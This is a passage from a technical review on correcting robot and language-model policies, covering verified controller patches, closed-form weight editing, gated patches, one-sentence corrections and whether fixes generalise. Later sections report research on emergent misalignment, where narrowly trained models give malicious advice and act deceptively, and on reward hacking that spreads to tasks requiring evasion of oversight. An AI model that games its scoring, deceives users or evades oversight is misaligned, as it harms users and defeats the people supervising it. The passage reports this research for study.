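The second test used a simulated car that steers around two obstacles. The car had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells and certified the car in 42 seconds. The test runs had almost never visited some of these cells. Either the runs had missed a rare failure, or the boxes were so large that they included states the car can't reach. The failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% and still produce no failures in 1,000 runs, so the runs don't show which explanation is right.

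The third test was docking a spacecraft. The least safe of three controllers failed in about a quarter of the test runs from the chosen starting region, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of more than 300 million cells for it. ReachECO left another controller unchanged because it already passed from that region, although it failed in some runs from elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues also estimated how large the patch circuits would be if engineers skipped the forward computation and patched every cell that obeys the rule but from which the controller's next action could break it. Those circuits would be far larger because they would cover many states the spacecraft never reaches.

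All three systems are small. Cruise control has two state variables, and the car and the spacecraft have four each. Adding a fifth variable to the spacecraft, divided as finely as the others, would multiply the number of cells by about 160, and a camera image has thousands of variables. The cruise-control model also assumes unrealistically strong brakes, with a deceleration about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

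The delivery cart might just fit, if its state consists of two coordinates, a heading and a speed. But braking from 3 to 1 m/s takes 2 seconds, which is 20 decisions at ten per second. In the cruise-control tests, searching over 11 possible actions became infeasible when ReachECO had to look 11 or more decisions ahead. The engineers would do better to supply the braking formula, so that the search looks only one decision ahead. They would also need the controller to be a circuit. If the base policy is an ordinary network, they would have to train a circuit to replace it, which could change the cart's driving everywhere before the repair starts.

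### Protecting deliveries that already succeed

Engineers who can't patch individual cells can protect outcomes instead of actions. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as repairing as many failing starting states as possible without losing any that already succeed. Every delivery the cart made on time before the repair would still have to arrive on time, but the cart could take a different route.

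Their method divides the starting states into small regions. A verifier first proves which regions always lead to success, and these become protected. The method then makes random changes to the network's weights and keeps those that help a failing region, along with some that don't, to avoid getting stuck. It rejects any change that makes a sampled start in a protected region fail. At the end, the verifier checks all the regions again.

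| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Regions proved successful before repair | 141 | 366 |
| Regions with known failures | 896 | 523 |
| Repaired, with protection | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) |
| Protected regions lost | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired, without protection | 730 (81.4%) | 189 (36.1%) |
| Proved regions lost without protection | 9 | 29 |

The underwater vehicle had to stay within a set distance of a pipe, and the mountain car had to get up a hill in time. Protection ruled out none of the repairs for the vehicle but about a third of them for the car.

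A region counts as "repaired" if none of 100 sampled starts in it fails. For the underwater vehicle, the number of regions with a proof rose only from 141 to 173, so most of the 730 repairs were tested but not proven. A region counts as "lost" if it no longer passes the verifier. The underwater vehicle's nine lost regions may still have been safe, since the paper's totals imply that sampling found no failures in them.

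The method doesn't initially protect a safe region if the verifier can't prove it safe. The mountain car had 11 regions with neither a proof nor a known failure. Judging from the totals, 10 of them contained failures after the repair. Even the protected regions aren't guaranteed to pass the final check, because the search tests only samples. They all passed in both tasks, but if one hadn't, the engineers would have had to run the repair again with different settings.

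### Replaying recorded successes exactly

Li and colleagues set a stricter requirement, but for fewer runs. When a simulated humanoid's controller gains a new recovery skill, every recorded successful run must stay identical at every step.

The method finds a push from which the current controller can't recover, then searches for a corrective skill that works. It then fits an entry rule, which turns the skill on when a weighted sum of the controller's observations exceeds a threshold. The rule must be on at the moments when the skill helped and off in every state of the recorded successes. If no threshold separates the two, the method discards the skill. Finally, it replays every protected run and accepts the skill only if all of them come out the same.

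Each protected run must then repeat exactly in a deterministic simulator. The proof is by induction. If the robot's physical state and everything the controller remembers, such as its clock and previous corrections, are the same with and without the new skill at step t, they are also the same at step t + 1. The proof applies only to the recorded runs, so a push slightly different from a recorded one could still trigger the skill at the wrong time.

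Two rounds of updates on each of four motions added 62 recoveries over 192 pushes held out from training. The final controllers lost none of the base controllers' successes. One motion lost a success after the first update but regained it with the second. The temporary loss broke the researchers' original rule against any harm at any stage, which they then relaxed.

To measure the constraint's effect, Li and colleagues refitted the entry rules without the recorded successes. This gained 33 recoveries and lost 11, which gives the 22 extra recoveries mentioned earlier. The 8 protected runs that failed are in addition to the 11 lost. The results varied by motion. For one motion, the constraint prevented 13 recoveries and saved none. For a forward lunge, it prevented 9 and saved 6, and without it more than a third of the lunge's protected runs failed.

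They also tried to regain the lost recoveries by excluding only the recorded runs that had actually changed, but this regained essentially none of them. The runs they could safely stop excluding were ones where the skill had never tried to act, so excluding them had not restricted it. The restriction came from the runs where the skill did try to act, and those still had to be excluded.

The cart's engineers would face the same conflict in the braking strip. Suppose a recorded delivery passes the entrance to the bay at 3 m/s without turning in. If the entry rule uses only position and speed, then 3 meters before the entrance it can't distinguish that cart from one moving at the same speed that is about to turn in, so it must apply to both or neither. To slow the turning cart without changing the recorded delivery, the engineers would have to add the planned route to the rule's inputs.

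## Can the correction be written into the weights of a large model?

Suppose a large model drives the cart, using camera images and a written instruction such as "bring the parcel to dock 4". Such a model is far too big for patches that come with proofs, but engineers can still change some of its weights directly or add a small trained component inside it. The methods below rely on tests, rather than proofs, for evidence that the model obeys the correction and that the rest of its behavior stays the same.

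### A layer as a store of keys and values

Each layer of a large model has a step that multiplies a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W and adds the result, xW, to a running total that later layers use. Editing methods treat this step as a lookup table, where x is the *key* and xW is the *value* stored under it.

To change several values at once, engineers put the keys in the rows of a matrix K and the desired changes to their values in the rows of a matrix V. They then add this matrix to W:

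ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The formula gives the edit that minimizes the squared error in the requested changes plus λ times the squared size of the edit. Researchers call this method *closed-form* editing because it gives the answer in one calculation, without training steps.

For a single key k and a requested change v, the formula changes the output for any input x by

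(x·k) / (k·k + λ) × v

where x·k is the inner product of x and k. As with interference between gradients, the side effect on x depends on how much the two overlap.

For example, a layer could take two inputs, how much the scene looks like the bay and how much it looks like a corridor, and output the cart's speed and its distance from the wall. If both rows of W are (3, 0.5), the cart drives at 3 m/s, half a meter from the wall, whether the input is (1, 0) in the bay, (0, 1) in a corridor or (0.5, 0.5) in the packing aisle.

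The engineers want to reduce the speed in the bay by 2 m/s, so k = (1, 0) and v = (−2, 0). With λ = 0, ΔW has the rows (−2, 0) and (0, 0), and the new W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (3, 0.5). The distance from the wall stays the same everywhere, but the speeds change:

| Key | Before | After editing the bay | After also protecting the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay (1, 0) | 3 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Corridor (0, 1) | 3 m/s | 3 m/s | 5 m/s |
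| Packing aisle (0.5, 0.5) | 3 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |

The corridor's key is *orthogonal* to the bay's, meaning their overlap is zero, so its speed doesn't change. The aisle's key overlaps with the bay's, so the cart slows down there too. The last column shows what happens if the engineers add the aisle as a second key with a requested change of zero. The aisle keeps its speed, but the corridor's speed rises to 5 m/s, because the corridor's key equals twice the aisle's minus the bay's. A layer with two inputs can meet only two independent requests. Real layers have thousands of inputs, but they also store far more.

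A positive λ keeps the edit small but makes it less exact. With λ = 0.25, the cart would slow only to 1.4 m/s in the bay. Even an exact edit sets only one layer's output for the recorded keys. It doesn't determine what later layers do with that output, or what happens when the bay looks different.

The formula comes from work on correcting facts in language models. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for the layer that seems to store a fact and rewrites one association there, such as the name of a country's president. Their follow-up, MEMIT, rewrites many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

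### Copying the effect of a clearer instruction

*Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) used the formula to repair a simulated robot arm that misread an instruction. The arm ran a 3.35-billion-parameter version of π0.5 that had not been trained on the test tasks. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", it lifted the cube a few centimeters and usually dropped it outside the bowl. It completed the task in 9 of 64 runs.

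To find the cause, they took 21 recorded decisions in which the policy let go too early and replayed them with different wordings, keeping the images, the arm's position and the random noise fixed. Renaming the cube made no difference. Putting "in the bowl" right after the cube prevented 18 to 20 of the 21 early releases. Apparently the policy had connected "in the bowl" only with the banana. The unedited policy succeeded in 22 of 32 runs when told "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", compared with 3 of 32 with the original wording.

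They then copied the effect of the clear wording into the weights:

1. **Record the keys.** Run six of the bad decisions with the original wording. In each of 17 layers, store the input to the step being edited at 72 positions, 32 of which correspond to parts of the camera images, and average it over the six decisions.
2. **Record the changes.** Run the same decisions with the clear wording. At each position, subtract what the layer added under the original wording from what it adds now.
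3. **Apply the formula** in each layer and add the result to the weights.

The edited policy then processes the original instruction roughly as the old policy processed the clear one. In 128 new runs with the original instruction, the edit raised successes from 27 to 106. It fixed 81 runs that had failed and caused 2 that had succeeded to fail. As a control, Abbas and Seraj applied an edit of the same size in random directions. On the first 64 of the 128 starts, the unedited policy succeeded 13 times, the random edit 9 times and the real edit 50 times. The unedited policy with the clear wording succeeded 57 times, so the edit reproduced most of the wording's effect but perhaps not all of it.

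It is less clear whether the edit preserved the policy's other behavior. The edit changed 13.4% of the policy's weights, mostly by tiny amounts. When Abbas and Seraj tried the edited policy on 15 other tasks, it improved at two of them. Successes at picking up a pair of glasses rose from 22 to 44 of 64, and at putting a cube to the left of a bowl from 8 to 36 of 64. The policy still never put the cube to the right of the bowl. Nobody had predicted the improvements, and they show that the edit changed behavior outside the instruction it was meant to fix.

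None of the differences on the other 13 tasks was statistically significant. But each comparison used only 16 or 32 pairs of runs, and even 32 pairs can reliably detect only a change of at least about 27 percentage points. The largest apparent loss was from 14 to 10 successes out of 16. Chance could explain it, since the unedited policy fell from 14 to 8 when it was run again.

### Placing the edit

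π0.5 has a vision-language part that processes the images and the instruction, an "action expert" that turns the result into movements, and a final layer that outputs them. Abbas and Seraj built the same fix into each part and tested all the versions from the same 64 starts:

| Where they put the edit | Successes out of 64 | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5 | – | – |
| Vision-language part | 55 | 50 | 0 |
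| Vision-language part and action expert | 43 | 41 | 3 |
| Action expert | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Final layer | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Final layer, with a gate | 30 | 28 | 3 |

The edit to the final layer failed because the keys overlapped, as with the bay and the packing aisle. It was supposed to keep the gripper closed while the arm carried the cube, but it pushed the gripper toward closing almost as hard when the arm was reaching for the banana. In 94% of runs, the gripper closed during the first batch of movements, before the arm had reached anything. The gated version was much more selective because it acts mainly in states that resemble an early release, but it didn't help with the glasses or with the cube to the left of the bowl.

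The correction worked best in the part of the model where the two wordings first make a difference. The edit there had to be only about 1.7% of the size of the weights in a typical layer, while in the action expert it had to be about as large as the weights themselves.

### What an edit can't supply

The gated edit came from another experiment, in which Abbas and Seraj gave each of seven instances of the language model Claude Opus one failing task. The instances could inspect and rewrite the policy's weights but couldn't train it. Only the one working on the cube and the banana produced an edit that passed the final test, raising successes from 11 to 27 of 64. It had found that the wording was the problem without being told. Two others submitted edits whose gains could be due to chance, and four submitted the policy unchanged.

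The instance working on a stacking task later got more time. The arm kept closing its empty gripper above two stacked cubes. A new edit reduced these mistakes from 73 to 5 in 32 practice runs. In the final test, however, successes rose only from 35 to 39 of 64, which could be chance. The arm now reached the third cube more often but still couldn't place it reliably.

A well-known language-model result fits this pattern. As *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) recounts, Takehi and colleagues raised a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing about 0.016% of its weights. Critics pointed out that 93% of the original model's answers had hit the length limit because its reasoning looped. The edit let the model finish its answers but didn't teach it any mathematics.

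The cart's engineers should first look for an instruction that already makes the cart slow down, such as "drive at 1 m/s in the loading bay". If one works, they can copy its effect into the weights, although adding the sentence to every instruction would be simpler. The edit is useful mainly when they can't control the instructions, such as when another company's software sends them. If no wording makes the cart slow down, this method has nothing to copy. Abbas and Seraj tested it on one policy in simulation and built edits for only one misread instruction, so it may work less well elsewhere.

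### When an edit to one scenario changes conduct in general

Weight edits can also target a language model's behavior. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, built the BehaviorBench benchmark from 1,001 moral scenarios in 10 existing datasets. In one scenario, a student discussing who contributed what to a group project can either give teammates credit, which is the good action, or exaggerate their own share, which is the bad one.

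The edit treats the scenario as a key and the action as its value. Researchers want the model to answer "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" with whichever action they have chosen. Other edits change the model's verdict on an action, for example from wrong to acceptable. In both cases, the stated goals are for the model to follow the edit in the edited scenario and behave as before everywhere else.

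Huang and colleagues edited nine models with public weights, toward good and bad conduct. ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning were both highly effective in the chosen scenario. The researchers couldn't edit the weights of 20 proprietary models, so they put the desired behavior in the prompt instead. Newer models generally resisted prompts toward bad conduct better than older ones.

But a single edit could also substantially raise or lower how often the model chose or recognized the right action in other scenarios. Answers about justice and virtue changed the most, while answers about duties were more stable. A correction toward honesty might therefore also improve conduct the reviewer never mentioned, but a bad edit can worsen such conduct in the same way. Narrow fine-tuning can have similarly broad effects.

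Ordinary tests would have missed the change. The researchers also gave an edited model, Llama 3 8B, four tests of general knowledge and reasoning:

| Test | Before | After ROME or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 62.2% | 61.0–61.8% |
| Factual questions | 33.0% | 32.7–33.5% |
| Arithmetic problems | 99.6% | 99.4–99.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 85.2% | 84.5–85.1% |

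Taken alone, these scores suggest that the edit changed almost nothing else. However, BehaviorBench measures answers to written questions, so it doesn't show how an edited agent would act when using tools.

### Why edits damage other abilities

Other studies also found damage to abilities. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in a small model trained on an artificial world of 2,048 items arranged in three different circular orders. The model learned which item came one to four places before or after another. Its internal representations of the items formed rings that matched these orders. The model could also combine two steps to answer questions it had never seen.

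Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change single facts. Even when they corrected a fact the model had got wrong, its accuracy on facts it had learned in training, including those from the other two circles, fell by about 22 percentage points on average. When they replaced a correct fact with a false one, accuracy fell more the farther they moved the item. It fell by about 2 points when they moved the item one place, about 67 for two places, and about 75 for four.

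They call the suspected cause *representation shattering*. The model stores many facts in overlapping sets of numbers, and the way items are arranged lets it work out facts it hasn't memorized. An edit that moves one item far away distorts the arrangement of the others. The researchers measured this distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of items before and after each edit. Among the models with corrected facts, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy, though they don't claim to have proved that it causes the loss.

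The same pattern appeared in Llama 3 8B. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months, such as "eight months after January is August." The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring formed by the model's representations of the months broke up, and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. A correction that fits what a model has already learned may therefore be safer than one that contradicts it.

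Code shows the damage more directly, because a program either runs or doesn't. Chhetri, Siddique and Farooq (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, tried to teach three code-writing models to use a new version of a programming function. They then checked how many unrelated problems that a model had solved before the edit it could still solve after one edit:

| Method | CodeLlama | CodeQwen1.5 | DeepSeek-Coder |
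|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 92–94% | 97% | 79–86% |
| Fine-tuning | 93% | 95% | 84% |
| PMET | 17% | 89% | 14% |
| ROME | 18% | 39% | 14% |
| MEMIT | 6% | 66% | 16% |

PMET is similar to MEMIT. GRACE leaves the original weights unchanged and stores each edit in a separate memory. When an input matches a stored key, the stored edit replaces the model's internal state. Some of the small losses may be due to chance, since a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts worked.

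Most of the edits also failed at their purpose, as only about 6% of the programs used the new function correctly. Most of the programs that passed their tests did so without using it, so they would have counted as successes if only their results had been checked.

### Many edits in a row

A reviewer will rarely make only one correction. Chhetri and colleagues applied a series of edits to each of the three models, keeping the earlier edits in place. After editing with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, none of the programs the models wrote compiled. Fine-tuning did somewhat less damage, but it still cut CodeQwen1.5's success rate on unrelated problems from 61.9% to 4.3%. With GRACE, the rate was 61.0%.

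*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning has a worse reputation than it deserves. Editing studies usually train a model on one correction until it has learned it, then move on to the next without returning to earlier ones, so later corrections overwrite them. Yang, Tang and colleagues taught 1,000 facts to Llama 3 8B in five groups this way. By the end, the model gave the right answer for 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first. When they went through all the facts repeatedly, as in ordinary training, it learned 97% to 99% of every group.

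This alone didn't protect the model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues also averaged each update over many facts and limited training to a small part of the model, usually one matrix in a later layer. They call the combination LocFT-BF. After 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, it compared with two closed-form methods as follows:

| Method | Edited facts correct | Correct when reworded | General abilities (57.3% before) |
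|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% | 23.3% | 25.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% | 40.6% | 54.7% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that should leave chosen knowledge alone, which is a more thorough version of protecting the packing aisle. It did fairly well on this model but failed on the other two, where general abilities collapsed. LocFT-BF was more consistent. Yang and colleagues also used it to make 100,000 edits to a model with 72 billion parameters, which then answered correctly for 99.8% of the edited facts. The model's general ability score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

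This is strong evidence that training order caused much of the damage that earlier studies attributed to fine-tuning. It may also explain some of the losses Chhetri and colleagues found, since they applied their edits one after another. For a reviewer's corrections, the rewording column matters more than the first column. In the 100,000-edit test, the model answered only 57.6% of reworded questions correctly, and a correction that works for only one wording misses other cases it was meant to cover. The edits also concerned facts rather than behavior, and the general-ability scores come from the same kind of tests that missed the behavior changes in BehaviorBench.

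The method requires the engineers to keep every correction and retrain on all of them whenever a new one arrives. This would take little compute for a warehouse with a few dozen corrections.

### Adding gated patches to a frozen policy

Engineers can avoid overwriting anything by freezing the old weights and adding a small component. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) adds one to π0.5, just before the layer that outputs the robot's movements. The component contains eight small networks that can each add a correction to the policy's internal state h, and a router that selects among them. The router can also select a ninth option, "Null", which leaves h unchanged, so the policy outputs exactly what it would have output before.

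Training uses successful demonstrations to show which movements are right, and 50 successful and 50 failed runs per task to show when the policy needs help. A vision-language model marks where each failed run started to go wrong. Training rewards the router for choosing Null before that point. After it, training rewards corrections that move h toward the states of similar successful runs, and penalizes large corrections.

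The average success rate rose from 49.5% to 60.5% on four simulated tasks, from 28.0% to 37.5% when the researchers also changed the lighting, backgrounds and clutter, and from 41.1% to 57.8% on three tasks with real robots. The gate contributed to the gain, since a version without the Null option reached only 56.5% in the first test. Continuing to train the whole policy on successful demonstrations gave a success rate of 52.8%.

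The frozen weights protect old behavior only while the router selects Null, and there is no proof that it will do so in the right states. Yu and colleagues found that a simple classifier using h could tell reliable states from failing ones with 74% balanced accuracy (guessing would give 50%). The router is a different network from this classifier, but the result suggests that h doesn't separate the two kinds of state cleanly. The average success rates also don't show how many runs the patches harmed.

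A vision-language model given recordings of the cart speeding in the bay would probably mark the painted line as the point where each run went wrong. The router would then learn to leave the policy alone in the braking strip, so the engineers would have to move each mark back to the start of the strip.

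## Do local fixes carry over to new situations, or cause new failures?

The supervisor has watched one delivery, but the cart will make thousands more, with other loads and from other docks. Her correction helps on those trips if it turns more failures into successes than successes into failures. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues write this as

gain = p × ρ − (1 − p) × β

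Here p is the share of episodes in which the base policy fails, ρ is the share of those failures that the correction rescues, and β is the share of the base policy's successes that it harms. Suppose the correction rescues half of all failures and harms a tenth of all successes. If the base policy fails half the time, the success rate rises by 20 percentage points. If it fails a tenth of the time, the success rate falls by 4 percentage points.

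### One sentence, replayed on every run

Kwon and colleagues ran two large robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tasks outside their training set. One annotator sorted the failures into four kinds, counting each failing instruction once per policy:

| Kind of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | Told to take the middle bowl of a row, the robot takes the one in the middle of the camera image | 47% | 50% |
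| Wrong object | Told to take the milk, it takes a can | 25% | 22% |
| Wrong magnitude | It reaches the right object but grasps a few centimeters too shallowly | 23% | 22% |
| Abandoned plan | It completes the first part of the task and drops the second | 5% | 7% |

Their method can fix only errors of magnitude. A person watches a failed run and writes one sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model extracts an axis (vertical), a direction (down), a size ("more", which means 50% to 80% of the controller's largest step) and a time window. The system then adds this push to the policy's own movements, ramping it up from zero and back down within the window. The policy's weights don't change, and outside the window it acts alone. A push like this can't express "the other bowl". It can express "slower in the loading bay", because the cart already takes the right route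 to the right place and only its speed is wrong.

In simulation, π0.5 failed 139 runs on tasks from its training set, and 65 of them succeeded when retried with the correction. On the unfamiliar tasks, 33 of 328 failed runs succeeded when retried. Most of those 328 failures were of kinds that a sentence can't fix, and the researchers had written corrections for only four of the instructions.

The corrections worked best on tasks that failed the same way every time. A one-sentence correction fixed 9 of 10 failures at putting a bowl in a drawer. Corrections did worst at closing a drawer, where the failures were different each time. This is to be expected, because each correction applies during a fixed time window. If the cart's correction were "slower from second 20 to second 30", it would slow the cart in the bay only on deliveries that reach the bay at second 20.

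These recovery counts leave out successes that a correction would have turned into failures, because the simulation replayed a correction only after a failure. They also include some failures that a plain retry would have recovered, but Kwon and colleagues didn't test how many. For one task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door, they replayed the correction on all 50 episodes. It recovered 5 of 9 failures but turned 8 of 41 successes into failures, so the success rate fell from 82% to 76%. By the formula above, a correction with these rates helps only if the base policy fails more than 26% of the time, and here it failed 18% of the time. Using the correction only on retries would avoid this harm, but a retry can't undo a failure such as a cart speeding past a worker.

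After a real robot arm's base was moved, π0.5 picked up and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 trials in each of two conditions, and a new object in 2 of 30. With corrections applied on every trial, it succeeded in 30, 30 and 24 trials, respectively. Each failing run of ten trials got its own one-sentence correction, which took 40 to 80 seconds to write. The policy had succeeded at most twice in each of those runs, so there were few successes for the corrections to turn into failures. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, which had failed for lack of a plan, stayed at 0 of 30.

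The researchers wrote the sentences themselves, so the study doesn't show how well a warehouse supervisor would do. GPT-5 mini, given the same videos and the same format, recovered none of the simulated failures in up to ten attempts. The person's judgment of when and how far to push seems to matter more than the wording.

### One editor for many tasks

A replayed sentence steers the robot the same way whatever the camera shows. Huang and colleagues trained a small network to edit a robot arm's movements, and it can adapt because it receives the current camera images before each edit. The network learned by trial and error rather than from a reviewer, so the study covers how corrections transfer but not how well people give them.

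They trained three versions on 112 tasks and tested them on 18 others that the base policy had trained on but the editors had not.

| Version | Success | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editor | 23.3% | – | – |
| Adds a correction with a hard size limit | 50.0% | 36.8% | 10.2% |
| Adds a correction, with a penalty for departing from the base policy | 53.7% | 35.2% | 4.9% |
| Outputs the whole movement, with the same kind of penalty | 57.6% | 40.4% | 6.2% |

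Part of the gain comes from a weak starting point. In these tests, the robot executed five movements before looking again. The base policy normally executes eight, which gave a 41.2% success rate. The editors improved on that rate by 7 to 17 percentage points.

**Source breadth**, the number of tasks the editor practiced on, had the largest effect. The results for the version with a size limit were:

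| Practice tasks | Success on those tasks | Success on the 18 others | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 22.8% |
| 16 | 85.6% | 23.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| 112 | 93.6% | 50.0% | 36.8% | 10.2% |

The two-task editor eliminated nearly every success the base policy had on the other tasks, although it looked excellent on its own. The 112-task editor also trained for longer, but it had already reached 44.2% early in training, so the extra time doesn't explain the difference. Training on more tasks makes a new situation more likely to resemble one the editor has already been trained on. Huang and colleagues found that the typical visual distance from a new scene to the nearest training scene fell by about half as the number of training tasks grew.

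**Correction size** also matters. Halving every edit after training reduced the share of episodes harmed by the size-limited version from 11.5% to 5.6% and raised its success rate from 49.3% to 58.3%. With halved edits, the other two versions also harmed fewer episodes, and their success rates rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. But at a quarter of the original edit size, those two versions did worse than with full-size edits.

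This remedy works better for goals than for limits. If the correction makes the cart drive 2 m/s slower, halving the correction leaves the cart driving at 2 m/s in the bay, and it breaks the rule on every trip.

**Base competence** affects harm as the formula predicts. On nine tasks that the base policy solved at most 7% of the time, the editors added 31 to 42 points and harmed at most 2% of episodes, because the policy had few successes to lose. On five tasks that it solved at least half the time, the size-limited editor lost 2 points overall, while the other two gained 15 to 18. Losses on individual tasks could be much larger. Success at putting wine on a cabinet fell from 55% to 22–24% with two of the editors and stayed at 55% with the third.

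To test how much the editors adapted to each situation, Huang and colleagues replaced each editor's edits with its average edit from the practice tasks. The size-limited version lost only 3.2 points, which could be chance, so most of its benefit came from making the same edit everywhere. The two penalized versions lost 12.0 and 18.1 points, so they relied much more on adapting.

A test with a different simulator and base policy confirmed the danger of training an editor on too few tasks. An editor trained on four tasks raised success on them from 74.6% to 84.1%, but on 12 other tasks success fell from 71.0% to 25.2%, and the editor harmed half of all episodes. In a follow-up, halving the size of its edits reduced harm only from 48.3% to 40.5%, which didn't make up for the narrow training.

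### Turning remarks into reusable skills

Breadth can also come from collecting many people's corrections. Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, built a system called MEMO for a robot arm whose language model writes a short program for each step of a task. MEMO changes no weights. It keeps a "skillbook" of remarks and programs, and handles a correction as follows:

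1. **Rephrase the remark.** A language model removes details that apply only to the current scene. An instruction to put the gripper at certain coordinates to grab a handle becomes "move to the door handle".
2. **File it under an action and an object,** such as "open" and "toaster door". A more general remark, such as one about keeping a safe height above the table, goes under a key that applies to every task.
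3. **Save what works.** When a step succeeds, the language model turns its program into a template with the fixed numbers removed.
4. **Merge the entries.** Offline, the model combines remarks filed under the same key, drops repeats, and discards remarks that contradict a program that worked.
5. **Retrieve them.** Before a new step, the robot looks up entries with a similar action and object and uses them to write a new program.

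Twenty people, working one after another in half-hour sessions, gave a robot 224 corrections on 20 simulated tasks. Christie and colleagues then tested the robot on five new tasks without further corrections. It succeeded 78% of the time, compared with about 30% when its skillbook was empty and 42% for the next-best method.

The merging step accounted for much of this. Without it, the robot retrieved irrelevant remarks and wrote worse programs. It succeeded at pouring from a can 40% of the time without merging and 100% with it. On some tasks, the unmerged skillbook did worse than methods that made less use of people's corrections, so storing more corrections can cause new failures if the robot retrieves the wrong ones.

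The same skillbook also helped a real robot arm, which succeeded in 88% of attempts at the five tasks, versus 60% for an earlier method that stores corrections without merging them. People could give up to five further corrections per attempt, and MEMO needed an average of 1.5, compared with 2.8 for the earlier method. Each task had only five attempts, and the study didn't report whether the skillbook harmed performance on tasks the robot could already do.

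In MEMO, the rephrasing and the key together set the correction's scope. If the language model files the supervisor's remark under "drive" and "loading bay", the remark applies in any loading bay, including one at another warehouse. If the model rephrases the remark as "slow down in busy areas", it replaces the place rule with something closer to the people rule. The check against working programs might not catch this, because a program that speeds through the bay also delivers the parcel.

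### How narrow training spreads in language models

Fine-tuning a language model can change its behavior far more broadly than the trainers intended. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

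Betley and colleagues didn't see this change in models trained on secure code, or in models trained to write insecure code for harmless educational purposes. The second result suggests that insecure code alone didn't cause the change. The original examples fit both "write insecure code" and "harm the user", much as the supervisor's remark fit three different rules. The educational setting made the second reading less likely.

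Researchers still disagree about why narrow harmful training makes models broadly misaligned. *Follow the Gradient* describes one explanation, in which different kinds of narrow harmful training push models toward the same internal representation of general misalignment. On this account, general misalignment is a more stable solution than a narrow one and fits the training examples better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training toward a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that fit the examples equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

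They also found that the damage affects some questions far more than others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, so the side effects depend partly on what the model was like before the correction.

Less extreme lessons also carry over to new situations. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* studied *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the user wants. Training on tasks where hacking did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where it did serious harm. Training only on tasks without oversight raised the rate of hacking that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably made it easier for the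 hacking to carry over.

The examples that engineers choose to teach a correction can therefore matter as much as the correction. Suppose they want the agent that manages the cart's logs to stop asking about temporary files, and they train it on examples in which it silently skips a required confirmation. It might learn that temporary files need no confirmation, or that it may skip confirmations in general. Editing a model's answer to a single moral scenario, as in BehaviorBench, left a similar ambiguity.

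### Does a little good training reverse it?

Several researchers have reported that emergent misalignment is easy to undo. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) removed it by retraining on a small amount of data showing good behavior. If retraining always worked, a correction that spread too far would be a minor problem.

Rao and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. They prepared 6,000 questions about money, each with a safe answer and a risky one, and trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. During training, they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model score the replies.

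Rao and colleagues found that a model's apparent recovery after a brief correction depended on a superficial feature of the data, the length of the answers. In the original experiment, risky training quickly misaligned the model, but it recovered within about 40 safe examples and stayed aligned even when the risky training resumed. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and further risky training could misalign the model again. They tested one model and mainly one kind of advice, although they saw similar trends with medical advice.

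The scoring adds another uncertainty. Rao and colleagues counted a reply as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so a small change in score can change how a reply is classified. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which measured misalignment changed substantially when the same replies were scored with different judges or thresholds. That measure also failed to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

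*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* presents a benchmark of eight kinds of misbehavior. It pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one and reports ability, coherence and refusals separately. The paper describes the basic effect, that narrow training can spread to other behavior, as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, including methods that change very little of the model. The evidence for this effect is thus considerably stronger than the evidence that a few good examples will reverse it.

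### Fixes that move a failure out of sight

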